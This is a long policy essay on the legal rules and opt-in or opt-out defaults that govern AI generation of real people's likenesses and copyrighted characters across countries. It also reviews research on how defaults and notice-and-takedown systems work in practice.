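Under the Supreme Court's March 2026 ruling in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a company is liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement only if it intended the infringement. A copyright owner can show intent by proving that the company encouraged the infringement or built a service tailored to it. The court ruled for an internet provider that had kept serving customers it knew were pirating music. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* begins with an earlier case, over Sony's Betamax video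 recorder. Universal and Disney sued because viewers could use it to tape films at home, and Sony won in 1984 because the recorder had substantial lawful uses. The file-sharing company Grokster lost in 2005 because it had encouraged its users to infringe.

Lower courts are still working out what that means. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026) describes a ruling that encouraging infringement is a way of proving contributory liability, not a separate claim. News publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft dropped their theory that the companies had materially contributed to infringement, and the judge then refused to let them add new theories, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). But a contributory claim against the chip maker NVIDIA survived. Frankfurt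 Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that NVIDIA's toolkit for building language models allegedly included scripts that fetched a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA compared the toolkit to Cox's internet service, but the court focused on the scripts. The court ruled only on what the plaintiffs alleged.

After *Cox*, a company is no longer liable as a contributor just because it knows from an owner's complaint that users are making infringing clips. If American courts decide that users make the clips, the company could allow a character whether or not its owner had opted out, unless it had encouraged infringement or was vicariously liable. If they decide that the company makes the clips, it needs permission for each character before the first clip, apart from fair uses.

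Courts in Germany and China have been more willing to hold the company responsible. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, liable when ChatGPT reproduced German song lyrics in response to simple prompts. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a Chinese AI service to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, for generating the Japanese superhero Ultraman, and to filter prompts so that ordinary requests would stop producing the character. A court in Hangzhou later held a platform partly responsible for letting users share small add-on models trained to draw the same character.

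### The studios against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which sells an image generator by subscription, in Los Angeles in June 2025. Warner Bros. sued in September, and the court has since joined the cases. Unlike most AI copyright suits, these focus on the model's output. The studios included many generated pictures of their characters in their complaints and argued that Midjourney could filter out those characters, since it already filters gore and adult content.

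Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* quotes a lawyer, Ambartsumian, who thought such controls would make Midjourney more like Sony's recorder and less like Grokster. She also thought Midjourney didn't want them, because its users like recognisable characters. She added that it isn't simple to tell whether a given output infringes, which is a fair point about parody but not about a plain portrait of Darth Vader.

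In July 2026 Midjourney asked Judge Kronstadt to rule that the studios' contributory infringement claim fails as a matter of law after *Cox*. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already succeeded with the same approach. Midjourney argued that it neither displayed the studios' material nor encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios replied that the Supreme Court had left room for claims about intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney responded in August that the claim requires "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement and that the studios had at best pieced together other people's conduct, according to MLex's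 *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

Winning that motion would not end the case, because the studios also accuse Midjourney of copying directly. The two sides are still exchanging evidence. On 29 September a magistrate judge approved their agreed procedure for Midjourney to copy all the image and video data behind versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026)). Midjourney wants to investigate the studios' own use of AI and has challenged a ruling that limited how far it could do so.

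There is no known ruling yet on whether a generated character infringes copyright or whether fair use covers it. The case is an imperfect test of whether the law protects owners who haven't objected, since Disney and Universal say they wrote to Midjourney before suing. A ruling that Midjourney is directly liable for copying would protect those owners too, because direct liability doesn't depend on a warning. A ruling based on Midjourney's intentions might help only owners who can show that it promoted their characters.

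### Seedance 2.0 and other video generators

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released its Seedance 2.0 video model in February 2026. The Irish director Ruairi Robinson posted a clip that he said came from a two-line prompt, and wondered whether Hollywood was finished. Several studios complained within days. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association (MPA) sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter alleging "pervasive and widespread infringement". Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that the MPA had never sent one to a major AI company before.

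The dispute ended without a judgment on 17 August, when the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intentions that parties often don't intend to be enforceable in court. MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026) lists TikTok, the video editor CapCut and the creative app Dreamina among the services the memorandum covers. ByteDance had released Seedance 2.5 the month before, reportedly with the protections already in place, according to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026).

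Neither ByteDance nor the MPA has explained what the protections are, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA*. Seedance might block every character in a studio's catalogue or only the ones that studios report. Owners outside the MPA can't tell whether they get any protection.

Two other cases could still produce rulings. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the Hailuo video generator, making claims similar to those against Midjourney. ByteDance must also face a lawsuit accusing it of scraping YouTube videos to train its MagicVideo model (MediaPost, *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping*, 2026). That case concerns training, so a win for the plaintiffs wouldn't settle what Seedance may be used to depict.

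### The limits of state publicity rights

American likeness law began with a 1902 case in which New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had put on 25,000 posters without asking her. The public was angry, and a year later the state required written consent before anyone used a living person's name or picture "for advertising purposes or for the purposes of trade". New York still relies on that law and has no broader judge-made right, according to Rijo.

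A study found that 35 states recognised a right of publicity in 2020. Under this right, the default is opt-in, because an advertiser needs consent before using someone's face and can't treat silence as agreement. The right can also cover imitations. Ford hired a backup singer to imitate Bette Midler in a commercial after she declined to take part, and a jury awarded Midler $400,000. The federal appeals court that sided with her later let the game-show host Vanna White sue Samsung over an advert with a robot in a blonde wig.

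The right of publicity mainly covers commercial use. California's main statute applies to knowing use of a person's likeness in advertising or on products, and awards the greater of $750 or actual damages, plus profits. If a neighbour generates a video of a dental nurse shouting at a patient and sends it to the street's group chat, the video isn't advertising. She may have a claim for defamation or invasion of privacy, but for either she would have to prove more than that she didn't consent. It is also unclear whether a company that charges a subscription for its generator "uses" the likeness of everyone its customers depict.

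### Tennessee, California and New York

Three states have passed laws aimed at digital replicas, and they place the duty on different people.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, extended the state's existing protection of likeness to voice, real or simulated. It made it unlawful to publish someone's voice or likeness knowing that the person hasn't authorised it, even if the publisher isn't selling anything. The act also covers companies that distribute technology whose primary purpose is to reproduce a particular person's voice or likeness without authorisation. A website that sells a clone of one singer's voice is plainly at risk, but ChatGPT probably isn't, because it can draw almost anything.

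California passed two laws on replicas in September 2024. AB 2602 voids a contract term that lets a studio replace a performer's in-person work with a digital replica if the term doesn't describe the uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. This partly answers Rothman's worry about actors who sign away the rights to their likeness. Under AB 1836, anyone who produces or distributes a replica of a dead personality in a film, video or recording without prior consent owes at least $10,000, subject to exceptions such as news and satire. The protection lasts for 70 years after death and applies only to people whose identity had commercial value when they died.

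California's law on depicting famous dead people uses the word "produces", which covers making a video as well as posting it. A company that generated a film of Robin Williams for a user might have produced it, in which case the law would already require opt-in. No court seems to have decided this.

Since 2021, New York has restricted digital replicas of performers for 40 years after their death. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law requiring consent from heirs or executors for commercial uses of a dead person's likeness. She also signed a law, in effect since June 2026, that requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers". Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, points out that the disclosure law leaves out replicas of recognisable real people. Those replicas fall under the state's consent rules from 1903.

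### Who must act first under NO FAKES

The NO FAKES bill would replace some of this variety with a federal right to authorise digital replicas. Sixteen senators from both parties introduced the current version in May 2026. The Judiciary Committee approved an amended text on 18 June, and Senator Marsha Blackburn's office says the vote was unanimous (*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). Senator Cruz then blocked Blackburn's attempt to pass the bill on the Senate floor, so it is not law. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

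The headline right sounds like an opt-in default, but the bill treats the people involved in a clip differently. The amended text, in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), works roughly like this for an unauthorised video of the dental nurse:

- The user who posts the video is liable if he knows that she didn't authorise it, or deliberately avoids finding out. She doesn't have to object first.
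- The platform that hosts it is liable only after it receives a valid notice or a court order, or dodges one. It must then remove the video and, if it mainly hosts users' uploads, block matching copies that people upload later. The nurse has to act first.
- The company whose generator made the video is not liable for the user's posting, unless its product is "primarily designed" to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose.

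The bill wouldn't require OpenAI to refuse a request for a video of the nurse, or to keep a list of people who had agreed. If the user never publishes the video, nobody breaks the rule. A company that runs both a generator and a public feed, as OpenAI did with Sora, is in a more awkward position because it would be both the toolmaker and the host.

Meta's tagging feature would have been a good test of the bill. Meta promoted it as a way to put named Instagram users into pictures, and hadn't asked the account holders. A plaintiff could argue that Meta marketed a service for making replicas of identified people without authorisation. Meta could answer that it had no particular person in mind and that the service was a general image generator. It is unclear from the bill whether a court should judge the feature or the whole product.

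The bill protects the dead more broadly than the Copyright Office suggested. It covers people even if nobody ever paid for their image, so the parents of a teenager killed in a car crash would have a claim. Protection lasts ten years after death, and heirs can extend it five years at a time, up to 70 years, by showing recent authorised public use. A film or recording still on sale counts as use, so renewal would be easy for a star's estate but nearly impossible for the teenager's parents. Heirs of people who died at least ten years before the act took effect would have 90 days from that date to register, if they could show such use.

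It follows the Copyright Office in not letting living people sell the right outright. A licence could last at most ten years, or five for a child. It would have to be in writing and describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, unless a union agreement on replicas governs it. This would make it hard for a social network to collect permission through its terms of service, though an adult could still be bound for ten years by a contract they regret.

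As introduced in May, the bill would have kept state replica laws that existed on 2 January 2025 and overridden many later ones. Tennessee's law and both of California's would meet that cut-off, but New York's newer consent rule for heirs might not.

### Denmark's likeness law

In June 2025 Denmark's government announced cross-party backing for a copyright amendment that would bar people from publishing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without that person's consent. Performers would get a similar right over imitations of their performances. Protection would continue for 50 years after death.

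The Danish draft sets an opt-in rule for ordinary Danes as well as celebrities, and the subject wouldn't have to prove harm or commercial use. It exempts caricature, satire, parody and criticism of people in power, unless the imitation amounts to misinformation that could seriously endanger others' rights or interests. An image of the prime minister in a lifeboat would probably be legal. Like NO FAKES, the draft regulates publication, so a generator could still make the picture.

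The Danish government planned for the amendment to take effect on 31 March 2026. It isn't clear whether parliament passed it by then, or in what form, but readers can check the official gazette for the final act. The amendment would apply only in Denmark, though platforms may find it simpler to remove a video everywhere.

### Data protection in the EU and Britain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to generation itself. A company that turns a photo of an identifiable living person into a new picture is processing personal data and needs a legal basis to do so. The regulation usually doesn't apply to a user making a picture for private purposes, but it still applies to the company providing the generator.

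Consent is one legal basis, and the GDPR defines it as a clear affirmative act, which excludes silence and pre-ticked boxes. Meta could not have claimed that Instagram users consented to Muse Image by leaving two switches on. The regulation also requires companies to set their defaults so that personal data doesn't become accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the individual acts. Someone with a public Instagram account has already acted, but arguably only to share the original photos.

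Another basis is "legitimate interests", which lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's interests and rights. People can then object, so the default is opt-out. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adults in the EU who hadn't objected. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that users could opt out.

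Generating a recognisable picture of one person is more intrusive than learning patterns from millions of posts, so the balance could easily come out the other way. No court seems to have ruled on a feature like Meta's tagging. *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (CMS, 2026) warned that AI features that are on by default and draw on personal content carry privacy and regulatory risk, but it named no provision that Meta had broken. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content and disclose deepfakes, but these rules don't require them to get permission.

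The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, a gap that national laws partly fill. A German statute from 1907 still requires consent before anyone distributes or publicly displays a person's picture, with an exception for figures of contemporary history. For ten years after the person's death, relatives decide whether to consent. Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU but doesn't give people a general right over their own image. Celebrities there mostly sue when a product wrongly suggests that they endorsed it.

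### Japan, India and China

Japanese copyright law is more permissive about training than about generation. Since 2019 it has allowed companies to copy works for data analysis without permission, unless this would unreasonably harm the owner, and owners have no general right to opt out. A generated picture infringes if it is similar to a protected work and derives from it, as 2024 guidance from the Agency for Cultural Affairs confirmed. After Sora 2's launch, the Japanese minister responsible for AI and intellectual property asked OpenAI not to infringe, but the country's 2025 AI law has no fines to enforce such requests. Protection for a person's likeness comes from the courts. The Supreme Court recognised a right of publicity in 2012 but limited it to uses aimed solely at exploiting a person's power to attract customers.

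India has no statute on likeness either, but its courts have protected film stars. Anil Kapoor won an order from the Delhi High Court in 2023 against AI imitations of his image and voice, and Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Abhishek Bachchan won similar orders in 2025. The judges treat consent as necessary, but the person depicted has to sue to enforce it, which people who aren't famous are unlikely to do. Rules in force since February 2026 require services to label synthetic content and give platforms as little as three hours to act on official removal orders. Ordinary Indian copyright law requires permission to depict protected characters, and the compulsory licence proposed for AI training would not change that.

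China comes closest to an explicit opt-in default for faces. Its Civil Code prohibits making, using or publishing a person's portrait without consent, apart from exceptions such as news reporting, and specifically bans forging a portrait with information technology. Voices get similar protection. Because the rule covers making a portrait, it applies as soon as an image is generated. Under regulations from 2023, services that offer face or voice editing must also prompt users to tell the person being depicted, such as a friend or coworker, and get that person's separate consent.

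Users can easily click through a prompt, so the service may not know whether the person depicted agreed, just as OpenAI did not know when Sora users attested that their relatives had agreed. The Civil Code also lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents act against misuse of the portrait, or other close relatives if none of them is alive. Under this rule, Bernice King could bring a claim over the portrait of her father, Martin Luther King Jr., but no one could bring one for Abraham Lincoln, who has no living close relatives.

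### The one opt-out that lawmakers wrote into copyright

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis that AI training relies on, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For works online, the reservation must be in a suitable form, such as a machine-readable notice. The AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. Scientific research organisations may mine works even if the owner has reserved the right.

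Writing the opt-out into law didn't settle what counts as opting out. A German photographer sued LAION, the nonprofit that built a large image dataset, for using a picture of his from a website whose terms banned automated programs. In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg ruled against him. It found that the ban didn't count as an opt-out, partly because it was in plain English, which software in 2021 couldn't reliably read.

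The exception covers copying for analysis, but it doesn't license the pictures a model later produces. If a cartoon's owner didn't reserve rights, developers may train models on the cartoon, but the owner can still object when it appears in someone's generated video.

The British government has changed its position three times. In 2022 it proposed allowing text and data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out, but it dropped the plan in early 2023 after musicians, publishers and a parliamentary committee objected. In December 2024 it proposed a rule like the EU's as its preferred option. Of those who answered the consultation questionnaire, about 3% supported that option and 88% wanted to require developers to get a licence in every case. Creative workers had organized to respond, so the results reflect their opposition more than public opinion. In March 2026 the government said it no longer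 had a preferred option. British law therefore still requires permission to copy works for commercial training, at least when the copying happens in Britain.

### The defaults by country

| Place | Living person | Dead person | Protected character | Silent or unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, current law | Opt-in for adverts in most states, and for knowing publication in Tennessee | Varies by state; opt-in for famous people in California | Opt-in, except for fair use | Private clips; whether the company or the user makes the copy |
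| United States, if NO FAKES passes | Opt-in for whoever posts; platforms wait for a notice | Same, for 10 to 70 years | Not covered | Most general-purpose generators |
| Denmark, government draft | Opt-in for publishing | Opt-in for 50 years | Opt-in under existing copyright law | Generation without publishing |
| EU data protection and copyright | Opt-in if the company relies on consent; opt-out if it relies on legitimate interests | Left to national law | Opt-in, except for parody and similar uses | Which legal basis suits a likeness feature |
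| United Kingdom | Data protection as in the EU; no general image right | Almost nothing | Opt-in, with an exception for parody | Non-commercial replicas of the dead |
| Japan | Opt-in for mainly commercial uses | Little settled law | Opt-in for outputs; no permission needed for most training | Non-commercial replicas |
| India | Opt-in according to court orders, which a person must sue to get | Courts disagree | Opt-in, with fair-dealing exceptions | People who can't afford to sue |
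| China | Opt-in, including for making the picture | Close relatives can object | Opt-in; courts have ordered filters | How a service should verify consent |

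## How many people use an opt-out

When few people opt out, a company can conclude that everyone else is content, while its critics can say that most people never found the form. The number of opt-outs alone can't show who is right, but researchers have long studied what people do when a rule applies to them unless they act. Much of that work concerns organ donation, pensions and online advertising.

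### Organ donors

In the best-known experiment on defaults, published in 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where people were donors only if they signed up, and another imagined moving to a state where people were donors unless they declined. Switching from the default took one click. A third group had to choose with no default. The share of donors was 42% in the opt-in group, 82% in the opt-out group and 79% in the group with no default.

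The people who had to choose answered almost exactly like the opt-out group. In this case, silence under opt-out matched what people said when asked, and the opt-in default left out about half of the willing donors.

National registers showed a much wider gap. In four opt-in countries, the share of people counted as donors ranged from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands. In the opt-out countries, it ranged from 86% in Sweden to 99.98% in Austria. The Netherlands had mailed more than 12 million letters asking people to register, in a population of under 16 million, without changing its rate. It is very unlikely that nearly every Austrian wanted to donate, so Austria's rate mostly reflects people not opting out.

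Actual donations differed far less. After allowing for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in. Families can still refuse, and doctors may hesitate to treat silence as consent. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020) also found more consent, donation and transplantation under opt-out policies, but treated the policy as one factor among many.

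Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) replicated the experiment's result with a much larger sample, but they could not reproduce a 2002 finding that defaults affect whether people agree to receive health information. In that case, they found an effect of the question's wording but not of the default.

### Pension savers

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health and insurance company that changed its workplace pension in April 1998. Existing staff had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join. The company enrolled new staff automatically, at 3% of pay, unless they declined. Among staff with 3 to 15 months' service, 37% of those who had to sign up were saving, against 86% of those under automatic enrolment.

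When staff had to sign up, participation rose with pay, from 13% in the lowest-paid group to 68% in the highest. Automatic enrolment narrowed that range to between 80% and 95%. If opting out of an image generator works the same way, the people who manage it will tend to be better paid.

The default also affected people who would have joined anyway. About three-quarters of the automatically enrolled savers contributed exactly 3%, a rate that only about one in ten other savers chose. Some would probably have saved more if required to pick a rate, and many seem to have taken the company's figure as advice. An Instagram user who finds a switch already on may similarly assume that leaving it on is normal and safe.

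Later work found that much of the effect wears off. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed about 118,000 employees at nine firms and estimated that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Many employees who had to sign up eventually did, and many who changed jobs cashed out their savings. Some firms also raised contributions each year unless employees declined, and only 43% accepted the first increase.

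People do leave a default, then, when they can see it costing them money. A pension contribution appears on every payslip, but a woman may never learn that a stranger has put her face into a picture.

### The trouble with averages

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people, more than half of whom came from a single dataset. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points on average. The results varied a lot: ten sets showed no clear effect, and in two the default lowered uptake. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as something they already had. The team also checked whether journals had left out weak results. They found that, if anything, strong ones were missing, but warned that such checks are unreliable when studies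 differ this much.

Researchers later disputed an analysis of a larger collection of studies on "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented. The analysis put the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for failed studies that went unpublished and got 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12 or 0.23, depending on the method, and they called the evidence undecided. Goldstein himself co-signed a second critical letter, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

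The corrections have critics too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that they assume the true effects follow a bell curve, so an average near zero implies many harmful nudges that nobody published. The effects may instead be mostly small and positive, with a few large ones. Data Colada, a blog by researchers who check published findings, argued that the studies are too different for any average, corrected or not, to mean much.

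That last point seems right, so an average across studies of cafeteria portions and pension forms can't predict how many people will refuse to appear in generated pictures. Cases where people had to protect their data or change an app setting are closer comparisons.

### Tracking on the web and on iPhones

In 2010 the American advertising industry began letting people opt out of ads based on their browsing. To do so, they had to click a small icon on an ad and then opt out on a website. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, used records from an ad exchange and found that only 0.23% of the ads shown in the United States went to people who had opted out. In surveys, by contrast, people express strong concern about privacy. Those who opted out tended to be more technically skilled, and rates were higher in older and wealthier cities.

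Ads shown to people who had opted out sold for 52% less, which cost publishers and the exchange about $8.58 in ad spending for each American who opted out. The industry that ran the opt-out therefore had a reason not to make it easy to use.

In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) describes this as, in effect, a move from opt-out to opt-in. Soon afterwards, the analytics firm Flurry found that 4% of American users and 12% of users worldwide were agreeing to be tracked, according to IAPP's *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT*.

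Agreement has risen since. Adjust (2026), a firm that measures advertising in apps, put the worldwide rate at 38% in early 2026, up from 35% a year earlier. Rates depend heavily on which firm measures them. AppsFlyer, a rival firm, reported 47% in Germany and just under 51% in France in 2025, according to IT Brief UK. Adjust's figure also excludes iPhone owners who have used the option to turn off all such requests at once. If a third of owners had done so, 38% of the rest would be about a quarter of all owners.

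Almost nobody refused tracking when they had to find a website to do it, but most people refused when a question appeared on the screen. One figure counts ads and the other counts people, and they come from different years and kinds of tracking. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain unless many people who didn't opt out under the first system would have refused if asked.

### A safety tool that teenagers had to find

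A group of 29 US states took Meta to trial in 2026, accusing it of deliberately hooking children on its apps. According to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*, jurors saw internal documents about two optional Instagram features. Take a Break, which reminds users to stop scrolling, had reached 1.8% adoption, and Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, had reached 8.7%.

When Meta launched the reminders in 2021, it said that over 90% of teenagers who set them kept them on. That figure covered only the few who had found the setting and didn't measure what share of teenagers they were.

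Meta later turned the features on by default in its Teen Accounts, which launched in 2024. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that usage had improved significantly since the early figures, but without a number it is hard to tell how much the new default helped. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on the features, said that managers had declined to turn Quiet Mode on by default for younger teenagers, and that doing so for the safety features would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement. If he is right, Meta knew how much a default could affect engagement well before it left the tagging switches on for Muse Image.

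### Websites that refuse AI training

More rights-holders seem to use opt-outs from AI training, partly because one website manager can act for thousands of pages. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, audited the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. It estimated that owners had fully closed off about 5% of the text overall and 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources. News and finance sites are especially likely to restrict crawlers, the programs that collect pages.

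Individual artists can do less. An illustrator whose drawing appears on a client's site, a shop page and a fan blog doesn't control any of those sites' robots.txt files, which tell crawlers what to avoid. Hutiri and colleagues also note that a page redirect can erase a stated preference. They list ten formats for stating one, which differ in what they cover. The learners.txt format covers only training, while the internet company Cloudflare's version also covers what AI systems produce. An artist would have to keep up with these formats, and with each new AI company, for as long as the work was online.

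Many owners also doubt that companies will honour their choice, with reason, because crawlers often skip or ignore the instructions. Some put their work behind a paywall, take it down, or use tools meant to corrupt any model that trains on it. These owners clearly object, but a company that counts only completed opt-out forms would miss them.

### Showing YouTube a face to protect it

YouTube's likeness detection tool looks for videos in which AI has altered or generated someone's face. It applies at the distribution stage. People who enrol see a list of possible matches and can ask for their removal. According to *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026), YouTube opened the tool to members of its Partner Program, which shares ad revenue with creators, in late 2025, and to politicians, officials and journalists in March 2026. By October any adult could use it.

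To enrol, YouTube requires applicants to:

- be over 18, and own or manage a channel
- agree to let YouTube search for them with biometric technology
- submit a government ID and a short video of their face
- wait up to five days for verification

YouTube dropped the channel requirement for celebrities in April, according to its *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). YouTube builds a template of each person's face from the selfie video and their own uploads, and can keep the template for up to three years after they last sign in. It deletes the template if they leave, and says it won't train its generative models on this material without consent.

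The protection is limited. The system checks each new upload once, so it won't search for older videos. It matches faces but not yet voices, and some matches are genuine footage. YouTube may also refuse to remove a fake, for instance because it is satire.

It is unclear how many people have enrolled in YouTube's likeness detection tool. YouTube would not tell Axios who was in the March pilot, even when asked about Donald Trump, according to *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026), and there seems to be no public total since. YouTube has called the number of removals "very small", according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*. That could mean that there are few harmful fakes, that few people have enrolled, or that enrolled people don't mind most of what they find. TikTok was testing a similar tool for creators by July 2026,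 according to Priyadarshini's *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (2026). It is also unclear how many creators are in that test.

To use YouTube's tool, people must submit images of their faces, as they would for a blocklist of faces, and must also provide a legal name and ID. Someone hiding from a violent former partner might benefit most from the tool but also have the most reason not to submit those details. YouTube also has to scan the faces of everyone else in the videos, including children, although it says it discards those scans immediately.

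A strict opt-in default largely avoids this problem, because only people who want to appear, such as Sora's cameo users, have to submit their faces. Characters don't raise the problem under either default, because a rights holder such as Paramount gives up no privacy by sending OpenAI pictures of SpongeBob.

### What silence can mean

Suppose Meta had kept its tagging feature, and 10 out of every 1,000 people with public accounts had turned it off. If all 1,000 had known about it, 99% would have chosen to leave it on. If only 40 had known, a quarter of those who knew would have turned it off. Meta could probably estimate which case was closer to the truth by counting how many people opened the settings page, but outsiders can't.

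Other people know about a feature and dislike it, but not enough to go through the opt-out process. A dental nurse might decide that an ID check and a selfie video are too much trouble to guard against a fake that may never appear. Her decision shows only that the risk bothers her less than the process does, and a company can make the process easier or harder by redesigning the form. Disney, which has lawyers to do the work, did opt out of Sora.

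Low take-up of an opt-out leaves a generator free to depict nearly everyone, whatever they think about it, but doesn't show whether they agree or object. Not signing up under an opt-in default is just as ambiguous. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, 37% of one group of recruits had joined the pension at first and 49% a year later, so some of the people who hadn't signed up were willing but slow. The number of people who recorded themselves for Sora would likewise understate how many were happy to appear.

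Asking people directly tells a company more about what they want than either default does. When asked, most people in the organ-donation experiment said yes, and most iPhone users said no to tracking. Meta could have asked every adult with a public account before it turned tagging on. Some would still have been undecided, and a company would need a default for them. When Virginia required people to answer a question about organ donation, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided.

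## What notice-and-takedown wrongly removes and what it misses

An opt-out default relies heavily on complaints, because someone who never opted out may still object once a picture of them appears. Websites have handled complaints about users' uploads for more than 25 years. Most concerned pirated films and music, but people have also used them to get sexual images of themselves taken down. Hosts have removed a good deal of lawful material in response and left a lot of harmful material online.

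### How a US copyright complaint works

Congress set up the main system in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 512 protects a host from liability for its users' copyright infringement as long as the host responds properly to complaints. Suppose a parodist uploads a video in which SpongeBob grumbles about Paramount's merchandising:

1. Paramount sends the host a signed notice identifying the show and the video's address. It states that it believes in good faith that nobody authorised the use, and declares under penalty of perjury that it may act for the owner.
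2. The host removes the video "expeditiously", which has no fixed meaning in days, and tells the parodist. It doesn't have to decide whether Paramount is right.
3. The parodist can send a counter-notice, declaring under penalty of perjury that she believes the removal was a mistake. She must give her name, address and phone number and accept that Paramount can sue her in federal court.
4. The host forwards the counter-notice to Paramount and restores the video 10 to 14 business days later, unless Paramount has sued.

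Hosts must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, so a parodist who loses several videos may lose the rest too.

A host that receives a takedown notice for a parody video has little reason to keep the video up. If it removes the video, it annoys one user but keeps its legal protection, including against a claim by that user. If it refuses and a court finds that the parody is not fair use, it could owe up to $150,000 in damages. The *Cox* ruling may have reduced this risk by narrowing contributory liability, but hosts built their systems under the older rule.

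Paramount risks little by sending a takedown notice. It must state under penalty of perjury that it has authority to act for the owner, but not that the video infringes. The parodist can win damages over a false notice only if Paramount knowingly misrepresented the facts. Stephanie Lenz sought such damages after Universal complained about her 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song and YouTube took it down. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Universal had to consider fair use before complaining, but that a sincere belief that the video was not fair use was enough, even if unreasonable.

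To recover a joke that took an afternoon to make, a parodist has to give a film studio her home address and agree that it can sue her. A topical joke will probably be stale by the time the host restores it.

### Requests to Google

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) is probably the fullest account of how this works. It is based on three studies. For the first, the researchers confidentially surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders. Most of the services still received few complaints and had people review them. Others received so many, mostly from software that searches the web for infringement on behalf of copyright owners, that they had automated their responses. Some had gone beyond what the law requires, for example by filtering uploads, as YouTube's Content ID does. The services generally described counter-notices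 as impractical and rare.

The second study used a random sample from more than 108 million requests sent over six months, most of which asked Google to remove links from its web search results. Researchers at Berkeley's law school checked the sampled requests by hand. They counted a request as questionable if something cast doubt on its validity, such as a possible fair use defence, a vague description of the work, a complaint that wasn't about copyright, or a target site that had closed. They didn't try to rule on each request as a court would.

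Nearly 30% of the sampled takedown requests were questionable. In about 4%, the targeted material didn't match the work that the sender said it infringed, which scales up to about 4.5 million requests in six months. Another 15% may not have identified the work or the material clearly enough, and about 7% raised a fair use question. All of the sampled requests appeared to come from automated systems. More than two-thirds concerned torrent or file-search sites, which people often use to find pirated films and music, so many of the remaining requests were probably justified. Some of the mistakes were harmless, such as those that led Google to drop a link to a dead site.

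For the third study, the team sampled requests about Google Image Search, and 70% raised serious questions. One person had sent 53% of the sample, and all of those requests were probably invalid. The rest came mostly from individuals and small businesses complaining about pictures on social media, blogs and personal websites. About 36% of these remaining requests raised serious questions. Nearly one in six raised doubts about whether the complaint concerned copyright, and one in nine raised a fair use question.

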